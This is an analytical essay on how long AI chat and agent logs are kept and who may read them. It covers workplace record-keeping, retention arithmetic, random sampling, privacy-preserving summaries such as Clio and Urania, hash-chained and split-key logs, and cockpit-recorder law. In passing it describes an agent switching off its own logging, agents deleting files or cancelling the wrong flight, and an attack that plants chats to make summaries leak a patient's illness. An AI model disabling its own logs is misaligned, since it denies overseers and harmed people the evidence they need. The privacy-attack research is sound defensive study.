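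In the first part of each meeting, when members present their views of the economy, newcomers used more numbers and covered a wider range of topics, which suggests that they had prepared better. In the second part, when members debate what to do about interest rates, the same newcomers interrupted less, kept to fewer topics and used less dissenting language. They seem to have become more careful to fit in when they had to speak without preparation.

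Hansen and colleagues compared the effects of better preparation and conformity by measuring how much later speakers took up each member's topics. Newcomers became more influential after 1993, especially with Greenspan, so the researchers concluded that preparation mattered at least as much as conformity. This evidence is reasonable but indirect, since colleagues can take up a newcomer's topics without making a better decision.

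Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, tried to estimate the quality of the decisions themselves. They modeled how members with different information, policy preferences and concern for their reputations choose what to recommend, and fitted the model to data from 1970 to 2008. Openness reduced dissent on average but raised the overall chance that a member recommended the right policy, though members did better in recessions and worse in booms. According to the model, recommendations improved mainly because members suppressed their own policy biases to look competent and impartial. The result depends heavily on the model, because nobody can directly observe the right recommendation, but it shows that dissent can fall without decisions getting worse.

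These studies support half of the Kentucky Attorney General's case for keeping officials' prompts private, because they show that officials speak less freely when they expect the public to read their words, even if only years later. They don't support the further claim that openness makes decisions worse, and they give some evidence that it improves them.

The benefits may not carry over to AI logs, however. Committee members could prepare in private before speaking on the record, but many officials use ChatGPT to do that preparation. The situation would have been more similar if the Federal Reserve had also taped members' talks with their advisers in the week before each meeting, which might have discouraged the questions that made them better prepared. Officials can also stop using a chatbot more easily than a committee member can avoid speaking at a meeting.

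### How employees work around records

Employees may respond to record-keeping by changing what goes into the record. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) use the title phrase to mean that an organization rearranges its work to produce records an auditor or regulator can use, and people adjust their conduct to those records. They surveyed 100 professionals in 21 countries who built, managed or used algorithmic systems for purposes such as hiring, purchasing and logistics.

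Most respondents thought well of record-keeping. Of the 58 who said it had changed their organization, 50 called the changes positive. In answer to another question, 22 respondents said they had seen employees' conduct change. Some of their examples were changes a regulator would want, such as staff taking more care over customers' details and documentation.

But 23 respondents said employees had resisted record-keeping or tried to evade it. One described people who altered large amounts of information to meet their performance targets and changed it back after the audit. Another said an "Orwellian feeling" made staff depressed and less focused. Employees may also have good reason to suspect that their employer will use the records for other purposes, since 47 respondents said their organizations used them to monitor or improve staff performance. Only 18 considered the reuse of data a concern.

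The 23 respondents were describing colleagues, and each might have had one person or a whole department in mind, so these figures don't show how common evasion is. The survey also covered many kinds of records, and chat logs differ from most of them because software saves the words automatically. An employee can't easily rewrite last month's prompts before an audit, but she can choose what to type. She might ask the company's assistant to "ensure full compliance with safety law" and ask someone her real question in person. The log would then mislead readers about what she knew, even though it accurately recorded what she typed.

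Workers already hide some of their AI use from the people who judge them. *The Fabricated Front* (Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra, 2026) analyzed 1,250 interviews about AI at work that Anthropic had conducted with an AI interviewer. A software developer said the programmers on the team shared their AI tools freely with one another but "completely hide it from management". The developer had finished one assignment in 16 minutes and kept the rest of the day for a long weekend. Consultants who charged fixed prices told their peers how they used AI but did not tell clients how much time it saved.

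Van Nuenen and colleagues suggest that workers are open with peers partly because peers can spot AI use anyway. The simpler explanation is that peers can't cut their pay or assign them more work. The evidence for this pattern is a few quoted cases rather than a count, and there are exceptions. One teacher of young children used AI to write observations for parents and kept this from colleagues because of the stigma.

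An employer might fairly object to the developer's long weekend, which a log with times would expose. But people also use AI to hide ignorance while they learn. A medical student in the same interviews used OpenEvidence, an AI tool for medical questions, to ask things "I'm too nervous to ask in real life" and to check a diagnosis before presenting to a senior doctor. A hospital that let supervisors read its logs to catch people like the developer would also expose people like the student. The student might then stop asking and guess instead, which might leave patients worse off.

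### Who reads the record, why and when

In most of these studies, the people who changed their behavior were reacting to someone with power over them. The freelancers in Almog's study reacted to a specialist who could affect their next job. The operators in Bernstein's study worked openly in front of teammates but hid their methods from managers, as the software developer did. A log that only an outside investigator can open after an accident should therefore discourage fewer questions than one that a supervisor sees every week, though none of these studies compared the two directly.

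The purpose of a record also matters, but a promise about its purpose may not be enough. Siegel and colleagues found signs that monitoring harms well-being more when employers combine it with performance targets and feedback. In Almog's study, workers knew that the specialist was instructed only to predict accuracy on the same task, but they still used less AI because the specialist could see how much they used. Keeping prompts hidden from managers may reassure workers more than letting managers see them and promising that they won't count.

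Delaying publication seems to protect candor less than one might expect. The Federal Reserve releases its transcripts after five years, when many decisions are no longer urgent, yet members changed how they spoke almost as soon as they knew the transcripts would be published. Central bankers have long public careers and reputations to protect, however, and the same delay might reassure a junior employee who expects to have left by then. None of these studies compared a short delay with a long one.

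There is even less evidence on whether giving workers a say helps. An operator suggested the curtain, but Bernstein put it up without asking the others or telling them why, so the experiment can't show whether consultation would have added anything. Ravid and colleagues found that employees had better attitudes toward monitoring when employers were open about it and made it less invasive, but employers can do both without letting workers help write the rules. Some of Chappidi and colleagues' respondents sensibly recommended explaining the purpose of the records and consulting those affected, but the survey did not test whether either step helps.

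### Moving to a personal account

An employee who doesn't want her employer to read a question can ask an AI on her own phone. Brokers used their own phones to send text messages for years, despite heavy fines for their firms. Avoiding the employer's records is even easier with AI, because she doesn't need a colleague to join her on another app.

None of these studies measured how many people switch to personal accounts when an employer starts keeping their prompts. The closest figure is that 23 out of 100 professionals had seen people resist or evade record-keeping. That is enough for an employer to expect some evasion, but not to estimate how much AI use would move to personal accounts.

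Which conversations employees move to personal accounts matters more than how many they move. Suppose a company's employees have 10,000 conversations a month with its assistant, and 100 of them would matter in a later investigation. When the company announces that it will keep all of them, employees move 5% of the routine conversations and half of the important ones to personal accounts. The company still has about 95% of the total, and its usage reports look almost normal, but it has lost half of the evidence it wanted.

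Sensitive conversations would probably move to other chatbots faster than routine ones, because the most revealing questions are often the easiest to ask elsewhere. An employee who wants last year's sales figures has good reason to keep using the company assistant, which can search the company's files. The dehumidifier manager could ask any chatbot "what happens if we don't report this?" without attaching a document.

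The manager's question might survive as evidence in her own chat history. But her employer might never learn that it was there, so nobody would tell her to keep it.

Moving to a personal account can also reduce her privacy overall, even though it keeps the question from her manager. If she pasted in the three complaints, her customers' details would go to a consumer service that has no obligations to her employer and may train on them and let contractors read them.

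Employers can block chatbots on office computers, but not on an employee's own phone. They have more influence over why employees switch to their phones. In these studies, people reacted mainly to who would see what they did. Employees might therefore be more willing to ask frank questions at a company that keeps prompts for six years but opens them only for a serious investigation than at one that deletes them after 30 days but sends managers a weekly summary.

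## Ways to keep evidence while limiting exposure

People seem to worry less about storage than about who might read their words. A company can therefore ease that worry by restricting who can open its logs and for what purpose. It can also keep fewer conversations, or less of each one. Each of these measures has a drawback, usually the loss of evidence that somebody might later need.

### The retention period

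A log can help an investigator only if someone discovers the incident before the log's deletion date. Suppose that an unnoticed incident has the same chance of coming to light every day, however long it has already gone unnoticed. The delay then follows an exponential distribution. If its mean is *m* days, the share of incidents whose logs survive a retention period of *T* days is:

1 − e^(−*T*/*m*)

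There is no reliable figure for *m*, so the estimates here use 120 days. A company that keeps logs for 30 days would save the evidence for 22% of incidents, compared with 78% at 180 days and 95% at 365. The number of stored conversations grows in proportion to *T*, so a thief who copied a 365-day archive would get 12 times as many as from a 30-day one. Extending the period from 30 days to 180 saves the logs of another 56% of incidents, while extending it from 180 to 365 adds even more storage but saves the logs of fewer than 20% more.

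A company can't choose a period from the average delay alone. The average is 120 days in every row of this table, but the share of logs that survive varies widely.

| Pattern of delay | Kept 30 days | Kept 180 days | Kept 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same chance of discovery every day | 22% | 78% | 95% |
| Half the incidents average 10 days, half average 230 | 54% | 77% | 90% |
| Every incident takes between 90 and 150 days | 0% | 100% | 100% |

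The middle row is probably the most realistic. A user may notice within days that an agent has deleted the wrong files, but a wrong answer about a legal duty can go unnoticed until someone gets hurt. In that case 30-day retention looks much better than in the exponential model, but nearly all the lost logs come from the half of problems that surface slowly. The log of the dehumidifier manager's question, which became important a year later, would be among them.

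A company that measures how long it takes to find incidents may underestimate the delay. If it deletes logs after 30 days and finds incidents only by searching those logs, it will never record a delay of more than 30 days, and its policy will appear to work. OpenAI and Anthropic could tell how late they had found the Medicare breach and the January incident only because they had kept the records.

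### Random samples

A company that wants to know how often its assistant breaks the rules doesn't need to keep every conversation. A random 1% sample of 100 million conversations contains 1 million. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 conversations, the sample will hold about 100 examples, give or take 20. That is enough to estimate how often the fault occurs and to look for patterns among the examples.

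The same sample has only a 1% chance of including any one person's log, so the family suing over the fire would almost certainly find nothing. Sampling also misses very rare faults. If a fault occurs once in 10 million conversations, the whole collection will contain about 10 cases, and the sample has a 90% chance of containing none of them.

Sampling works well alongside a short retention period. A company could keep everything for 30 days and a random 1% of chats for the rest of the year. This would take only 11% more storage than the 30-day rule alone, and staff could still compare this month's answers with last winter's. They could not follow one person's conversations over time, because the sample would rarely include two of that person's chats from the same week. Sampling whole accounts would solve that problem, but a year of someone's chats reveals far more about them than a single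 chat does.

The software should choose the sample when it stores the conversations, before anyone knows which ones will be embarrassing, and the company should then protect the chosen logs from deletion. Otherwise the company may have to replace deleted chats, as the publishers allege OpenAI did. Even if the deletions were innocent, replacements give the other side a reason to distrust the sample.

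### Longer retention for riskier uses

A company can also keep some kinds of conversation longer than others. Ezell and colleagues suggest longer storage when an agent helps with financial decisions, can make purchases through a user's accounts, or views material about weapons. Shi and DiFranzo propose retention rules for each class of action. They distinguish an agent that only reads from one that edits a local file, sends a message, spends money or does something hard to reverse.

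Suppose 5% of conversations fall into the risky classes and account for 60% of incidents, and the company keeps those conversations for a year and all others for 30 days. If the exponential model holds for both groups, with a mean delay of 120 days, the company still has logs for about 66% of incidents while storing 13% as much as it would if it kept everything for a year. If it used the same storage to keep all logs equally long, it could keep each for 47 days, and only 32% of incidents would still have a log.

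That gain depends on choosing the right classes. If the risky 5% accounted for only 5% of incidents, the company would save 26% of the logs, which is worse than treating every conversation alike. With these numbers, the risky classes need to contain at least 14% of incidents for separate treatment to be worthwhile.

Actions are easier to classify than topics. Software can detect a payment from an agent's tool call, but it has to interpret the text to classify a conversation as dangerous. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) found that Anthropic's safety classifiers had wrongly flagged requests for help with résumés, security-related programming questions, and the combat statistics of *Dungeons & Dragons* characters. Anthropic may keep flagged chats for up to two years, so wrongly flagging a résumé request can keep someone's address and work history in storage for longer.

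Classifying logs by action can also mean that records of bad advice are deleted too soon. The dehumidifier manager's assistant only searched some files and answered a question, so its log would be kept for the shortest period, although the answer may have contributed to a fire. This kind of schedule suits agents that act on their own better than assistants that advise people.

### Records without the text

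Copilot's audit record never includes the text of a conversation. PegasusAI Studio, a web portal where scientists use AI agents to run computations on shared machines, keeps prompts, answers and the exact commands an agent ran only for users who have opted in. For every user, it records how much they use the assistant and, after a failed computation, whether they asked for help and tried again (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, *Pegasus AI Studio*, 2026).

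Portal users make this choice during an introductory tour, with no answer selected in advance, and can change it later. If the software can't read the setting, it treats the answer as a refusal. A separate program removes the text from any record that isn't marked as having consent, so an outdated setting in one part of the system shouldn't expose anyone. This is a much fairer way to ask than Anthropic's 2025 pop-up about training.

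The design is less useful for investigating harm. If an agent destroyed the data of a user who had not opted in, an investigator could see that a tool had run but might not learn which command it had used. The facility's scheduling records would help if the agent had submitted a job to the shared machines, because those jobs carry the user's identity. Opt-in text is good for improving a product but poor for finding misconduct, because people who ask an agent to do something improper have the most reason to refuse. Thareja and colleagues' case studies test whether agents can build and repair scientific computations, so they don't show how often missing text would block an inquiry.

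### Summaries of many conversations

Anthropic's Clio, the subject of Tamkin and colleagues' paper, lets analysts study conversations without reading them. It works in four steps:

1. A model describes each conversation briefly and leaves out personal details.
2. Software groups similar descriptions and discards any group with too few accounts or conversations.
3. Another model writes a title and a short summary for each group, again without private information.
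4. A model checks the summaries and removes any group whose summary still contains private information.

The researchers tested Clio on 19,476 invented chats whose topics they already knew. It sorted them into the right broad categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. They also checked 5,000 real conversations and found no private information in the final groups. Clio has also revealed a network of automated accounts that used Claude to write spam for search engines. No one could have seen this abuse in a single chat, because none of the individual conversations broke Anthropic's rules.

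Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse. It also protects users less when Anthropic is looking for violations, because the company drops the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and lets a small number of authorized staff trace the results to individual accounts. Clio limits what most analysts see, but Anthropic still has the conversations until it deletes them.

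Even the summaries can reveal private information. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) ran their own copy of Clio on invented medical chats mixed with real chats from a public collection. They simulated an attacker who knew a patient's age, gender and one symptom and planted misleading chats. The published summaries disclosed the patient's illness in up to 65% of cases, and the automated privacy check missed major leaks. The attack succeeded less often on larger collections, and the researchers did not try it on Anthropic's live system.

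Anthropic began a pilot in August 2026 that lets outside researchers run studies with Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. Anthropic reported that hired testers could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the testers did not consider an outsider who plants chats, and that wider access gives people more reason to try this. Their criticism seems right, even though one of them, Kairouz, works at Google and helped to develop a rival system. However, the attacker would have to get enough planted chats into the set that Anthropic analyzes.

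The rival system is Urania. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, use differential privacy, which limits how much any one conversation can affect the published results. Let *x* and *x′* be two collections that differ by one conversation, *M* the method of analysis, and *E* any set of possible results. The method is (*ε*, *δ*)-differentially private if:

Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ e^*ε* · Pr[*M*(*x′*) ∈ *E*] + *δ*

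If *ε* and *δ* are small, someone who reads the results can learn very little about whether the manager's chat was in the collection. Urania achieves this by adding random noise to the groups, their sizes and the keyword counts. The model that writes the summaries receives only common keywords from a fixed list, not the conversations, so instructions planted in one chat can't make it reveal someone else's.

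Urania's privacy protections remove a lot of detail. At the loosest privacy setting, it covered 72% of the topics that a version without these protections found, and at the strictest only 8%. The number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. Even at the strictest setting, the stages add up to an *ε* of about 5, which allows one conversation to change the probability of a result by a factor of almost 150. At the loosest setting, the factor is about 24 million. These are worst-case limits, and actual leakage may be far smaller. But the guarantee covers only one conversation at a time, and Liu and colleagues leave protecting all of a person's conversations to future work.

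Google has since used Urania on real prompts to study how people create and edit images. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) describes the study and states that the summaries won't contain sensitive data even if the keywords do. This claim is too strong, since the method limits the risk of a leak without removing it. Researchers are still looking for better methods, and *SHIP* (2026) compares several, including Urania.

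A company could run such an analysis every month, delete the conversations and keep the summaries for years. Regulators could then see whether dangerous advice was becoming more common. The summaries would not help the family suing over the fire, because a differentially private result has to look almost the same whether or not the manager asked her question.

### Sealed logs

When a case does turn on one conversation, both sides need to know that nobody has edited it. A company can show this with hashes. A hash is a short string that software calculates from a record, and changing a single letter of the record produces a completely different string. In a chained log, the software calculates each hash from the new entry and the hash before it:

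*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

If the hash of each log entry is computed partly from the previous hash, anyone who changes an old entry has to change every later hash. If a company sends its latest hash to an outside organization every day, it can't rewrite yesterday's log without being caught. The outside organization doesn't need to see any of the text.

Hashes can't show that a log was originally complete or accurate. If an agent switches off its own logging, there is nothing to hash. Hashes can't restore a deleted conversation either, but they can authenticate a copy someone else has kept. A provider could give the user a full copy of each chat, delete its own after 30 days and keep only the hash. A year later, the manager could produce her copy and prove she hadn't altered it. She could also lose it or hide it, so this design mainly helps people who expect the record to support them. The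 software should add some random text to each entry before hashing it. Otherwise, someone could guess a short message such as "yes" and check the guess against the hash.

Encryption can control who reads a log. Suppose the provider encrypts each conversation with a different key, *K*. Software then generates a random string, *A*, of the same length as the key and calculates *B* = *K* ⊕ *A*, where ⊕ combines the two strings bit by bit. The provider keeps *A*, an independent custodian keeps *B*, and the software erases *K*. Neither organization can learn anything about the key from its own string, but together they can recover it, because *A* ⊕ *B* = *K*. Since each conversation has a different key, opening one would not open any others.

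This would stop a curious employee or a thief who broke into only one of the two organizations. It has several weak points:

- The provider's system has to read a prompt to answer it, so users must trust the provider to delete the unencrypted copy.
- Automated safety checks have to run before the provider seals the log, unless the custodian agrees to open it again.
- If either organization loses its string, the evidence is gone. Splitting the key among three organizations, any two of which can open the log, reduces that risk but makes collusion easier.
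- A court can order both organizations to cooperate.

Two-party encryption can enforce a rule about who opens a conversation and when, but someone still has to write the rule.

### The rules for cockpit recordings

US law has had a rule of this kind for airline crews for decades. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates crashes, can listen to the cockpit voice recording, but Title 49 of the U.S. Code restricts what the agency may publish and, in a separate section, what people can use in court. The table applies the same rules to the dehumidifier manager's log.

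| Subject | Rule for cockpit recordings | Equivalent for the manager's log |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | The NTSB may not release the recording, but must publish the parts of the transcript that it considers relevant to the accident | Investigators publish the wrong answer and the guideline it came from, and withhold the rest |
| Lawsuits | A party can get the recording only if a judge reviews it privately and finds it necessary for a fair trial | The judge reads the log before deciding whether the family's lawyer may see it |
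| Later use | The judge must limit the recording to that case and seal it if it becomes evidence | The lawyer can't pass the log to a reporter |
| Official report | No one may use any part of the NTSB's report in a suit for damages over the accident | The family has to prove its case without the investigators' report |

The NTSB can still refer to a cockpit recording when it makes safety recommendations, so secrecy doesn't prevent it from warning other airlines. Its *Cockpit Voice Recorder Handbook for Aviation Accident Investigation* (2019) warns employees that unauthorized release is grounds for disciplinary action. The law also bars the agency from disclosing safety information that someone volunteers outside an accident investigation if it finds that disclosure would discourage others from doing the same. An AI company that reported a near miss might want similar protection.

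In the dispute over ChatGPT logs, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations because they were relevant and the burden was proportionate. Under the cockpit standard, the publishers would have had to show that they could not get a fair trial without the conversations, and a judge would have had to review them in private, which would have been impossible for 20 million. The publishers would probably have had to accept a much smaller set or begin with the searches and counts that OpenAI offered. That would have protected many users but left the publishers more dependent on OpenAI to search for evidence against itself.

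The comparison with aviation has limits. Investigators usually learn of a crash within hours, so the recorder doesn't need to keep data for long. They also have the wreckage and the aircraft's maintenance records. After a chatbot gives bad advice, the log may be the only evidence, and a judge would often have to release it for the trial to be fair. Pilots are recorded at work, whereas many people confide in ChatGPT at home, which seems a reason to give ordinary users at least as much protection as pilots.

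Secrecy in court also has a drawback. A rule like the one for cockpit recordings would have kept the Tumbler Ridge shooter's full logs sealed, and the public would have depended on an investigator to choose the relevant excerpts. That is acceptable only if people trust the investigator.

These rules alone would not reassure employees either. They restrict the NTSB and people involved in lawsuits, but an AI version would also have to restrict the employer. Almog's experiment suggests that it should probably keep managers from opening the log at all.

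### Who could investigate

AI has no established equivalent of the NTSB. The organizations that might take on the work each lack something that it needs.

| Possible investigator | Advantage | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| The AI company | Has the logs and knows the system | Independence, and a good reason to publish findings that hurt it |
| An outside evaluator such as METR | Technical expertise | Legal power to demand records |
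| A regulator | Can demand records and compare companies | Often the expertise to analyze an incident in depth |
| A court | Can compel disclosure | A mandate to study causes that no party has raised |
| A public incident database | Collects cases from many companies | The logs |

Ezell and colleagues favor a large role for governments, which can require companies to report incidents and analyze their causes in comparable ways. The EU's AI Act already requires providers of general-purpose models that it classes as posing systemic risk to report serious incidents. But no secure, shared system exists yet for handling the sensitive logs behind such reports. Ezell and colleagues also warn that a closed investigation needs some public check, such as regular reports on trends or the release of part of the data.

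A separate public board that borrowed experts from groups like METR would probably work best. It should have the power to demand logs but not to fine companies, because people explain their mistakes more freely to someone who can't punish them. It would also need agreements with other countries. In the Medicare breach, for example, an American company had the agent's log and an Australian agency had the damaged system. Under aviation law, when another country leads a crash investigation, the NTSB generally waits to release its records until that country publishes its final report or two years have passed since the accident.

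### Logs in place of responsibility

Shi and DiFranzo object that better logs can make a company look accountable when nobody has to answer for what its agent did. They write that "observability can become a substitute for accountability". Suppose an agent cancels the wrong passenger's flight. The company may have a complete record of the cancellation, but the passenger may not know that an agent was involved, how to find the record or whom to ask for a refund. The passenger then has to prove the mistake, while the company has avoided the work of supervising the agent.

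The 63 papers and documents on AI agents that Shi and DiFranzo surveyed described monitoring far more often than ways to contest an action. Only six clearly described a pause before a consequential step, four an independent check of the agent's work, and two a way to undo the damage. The exact counts are uncertain because one main coder classified the documents and Shi and DiFranzo report no check by an independent second coder. Still, the difference between 37 documents and two is too large for a few coding errors to explain.

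The objection is a good reason to spend money on preventing errors as well as storing records. A confirmation screen before a flight is cancelled would help more passengers than an extra year of logs. But a passenger who wants a refund still needs evidence, and so does a company that wants to stop the error from recurring. Shi and DiFranzo accept this, and want each consequential action to have an identifier that the affected person can use to find the record, request a review and keep the evidence from expiring.

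### Who decides which evidence survives

People who distrust AI companies may object that these designs keep too little and let the provider choose what to discard. The provider, which may also be the defendant, sets the retention period, defines the risky uses and decides what a summary leaves out. Ezell and colleagues note that developers have poor incentives to share some of their findings, and a company reluctant to share a finding has little reason to preserve the evidence behind it.

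Keeping everything would remove much of the provider's discretion, but it would expose every user in order to control a few companies. It is better to take particular decisions away from the provider. An outside organization could supply the random numbers that select the sample, hold the daily hashes and keep half of each encryption key. A regulator could define the risky classes of conversation and check whether incidents that later come to light fall within them. The provider would still run the system, so inspectors would have to confirm that it logged what it was supposed to.

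Users could also make some of these decisions. A "preserve this conversation" button would let someone who received alarming advice save the full log, including the model version and retrieved documents, which a screenshot usually leaves out. The button wouldn't help people who never saw the conversation. The family whose house burned down had no reason to know that the manager had asked the assistant anything, so their evidence would survive only if the retention rules already covered ordinary questions like hers.
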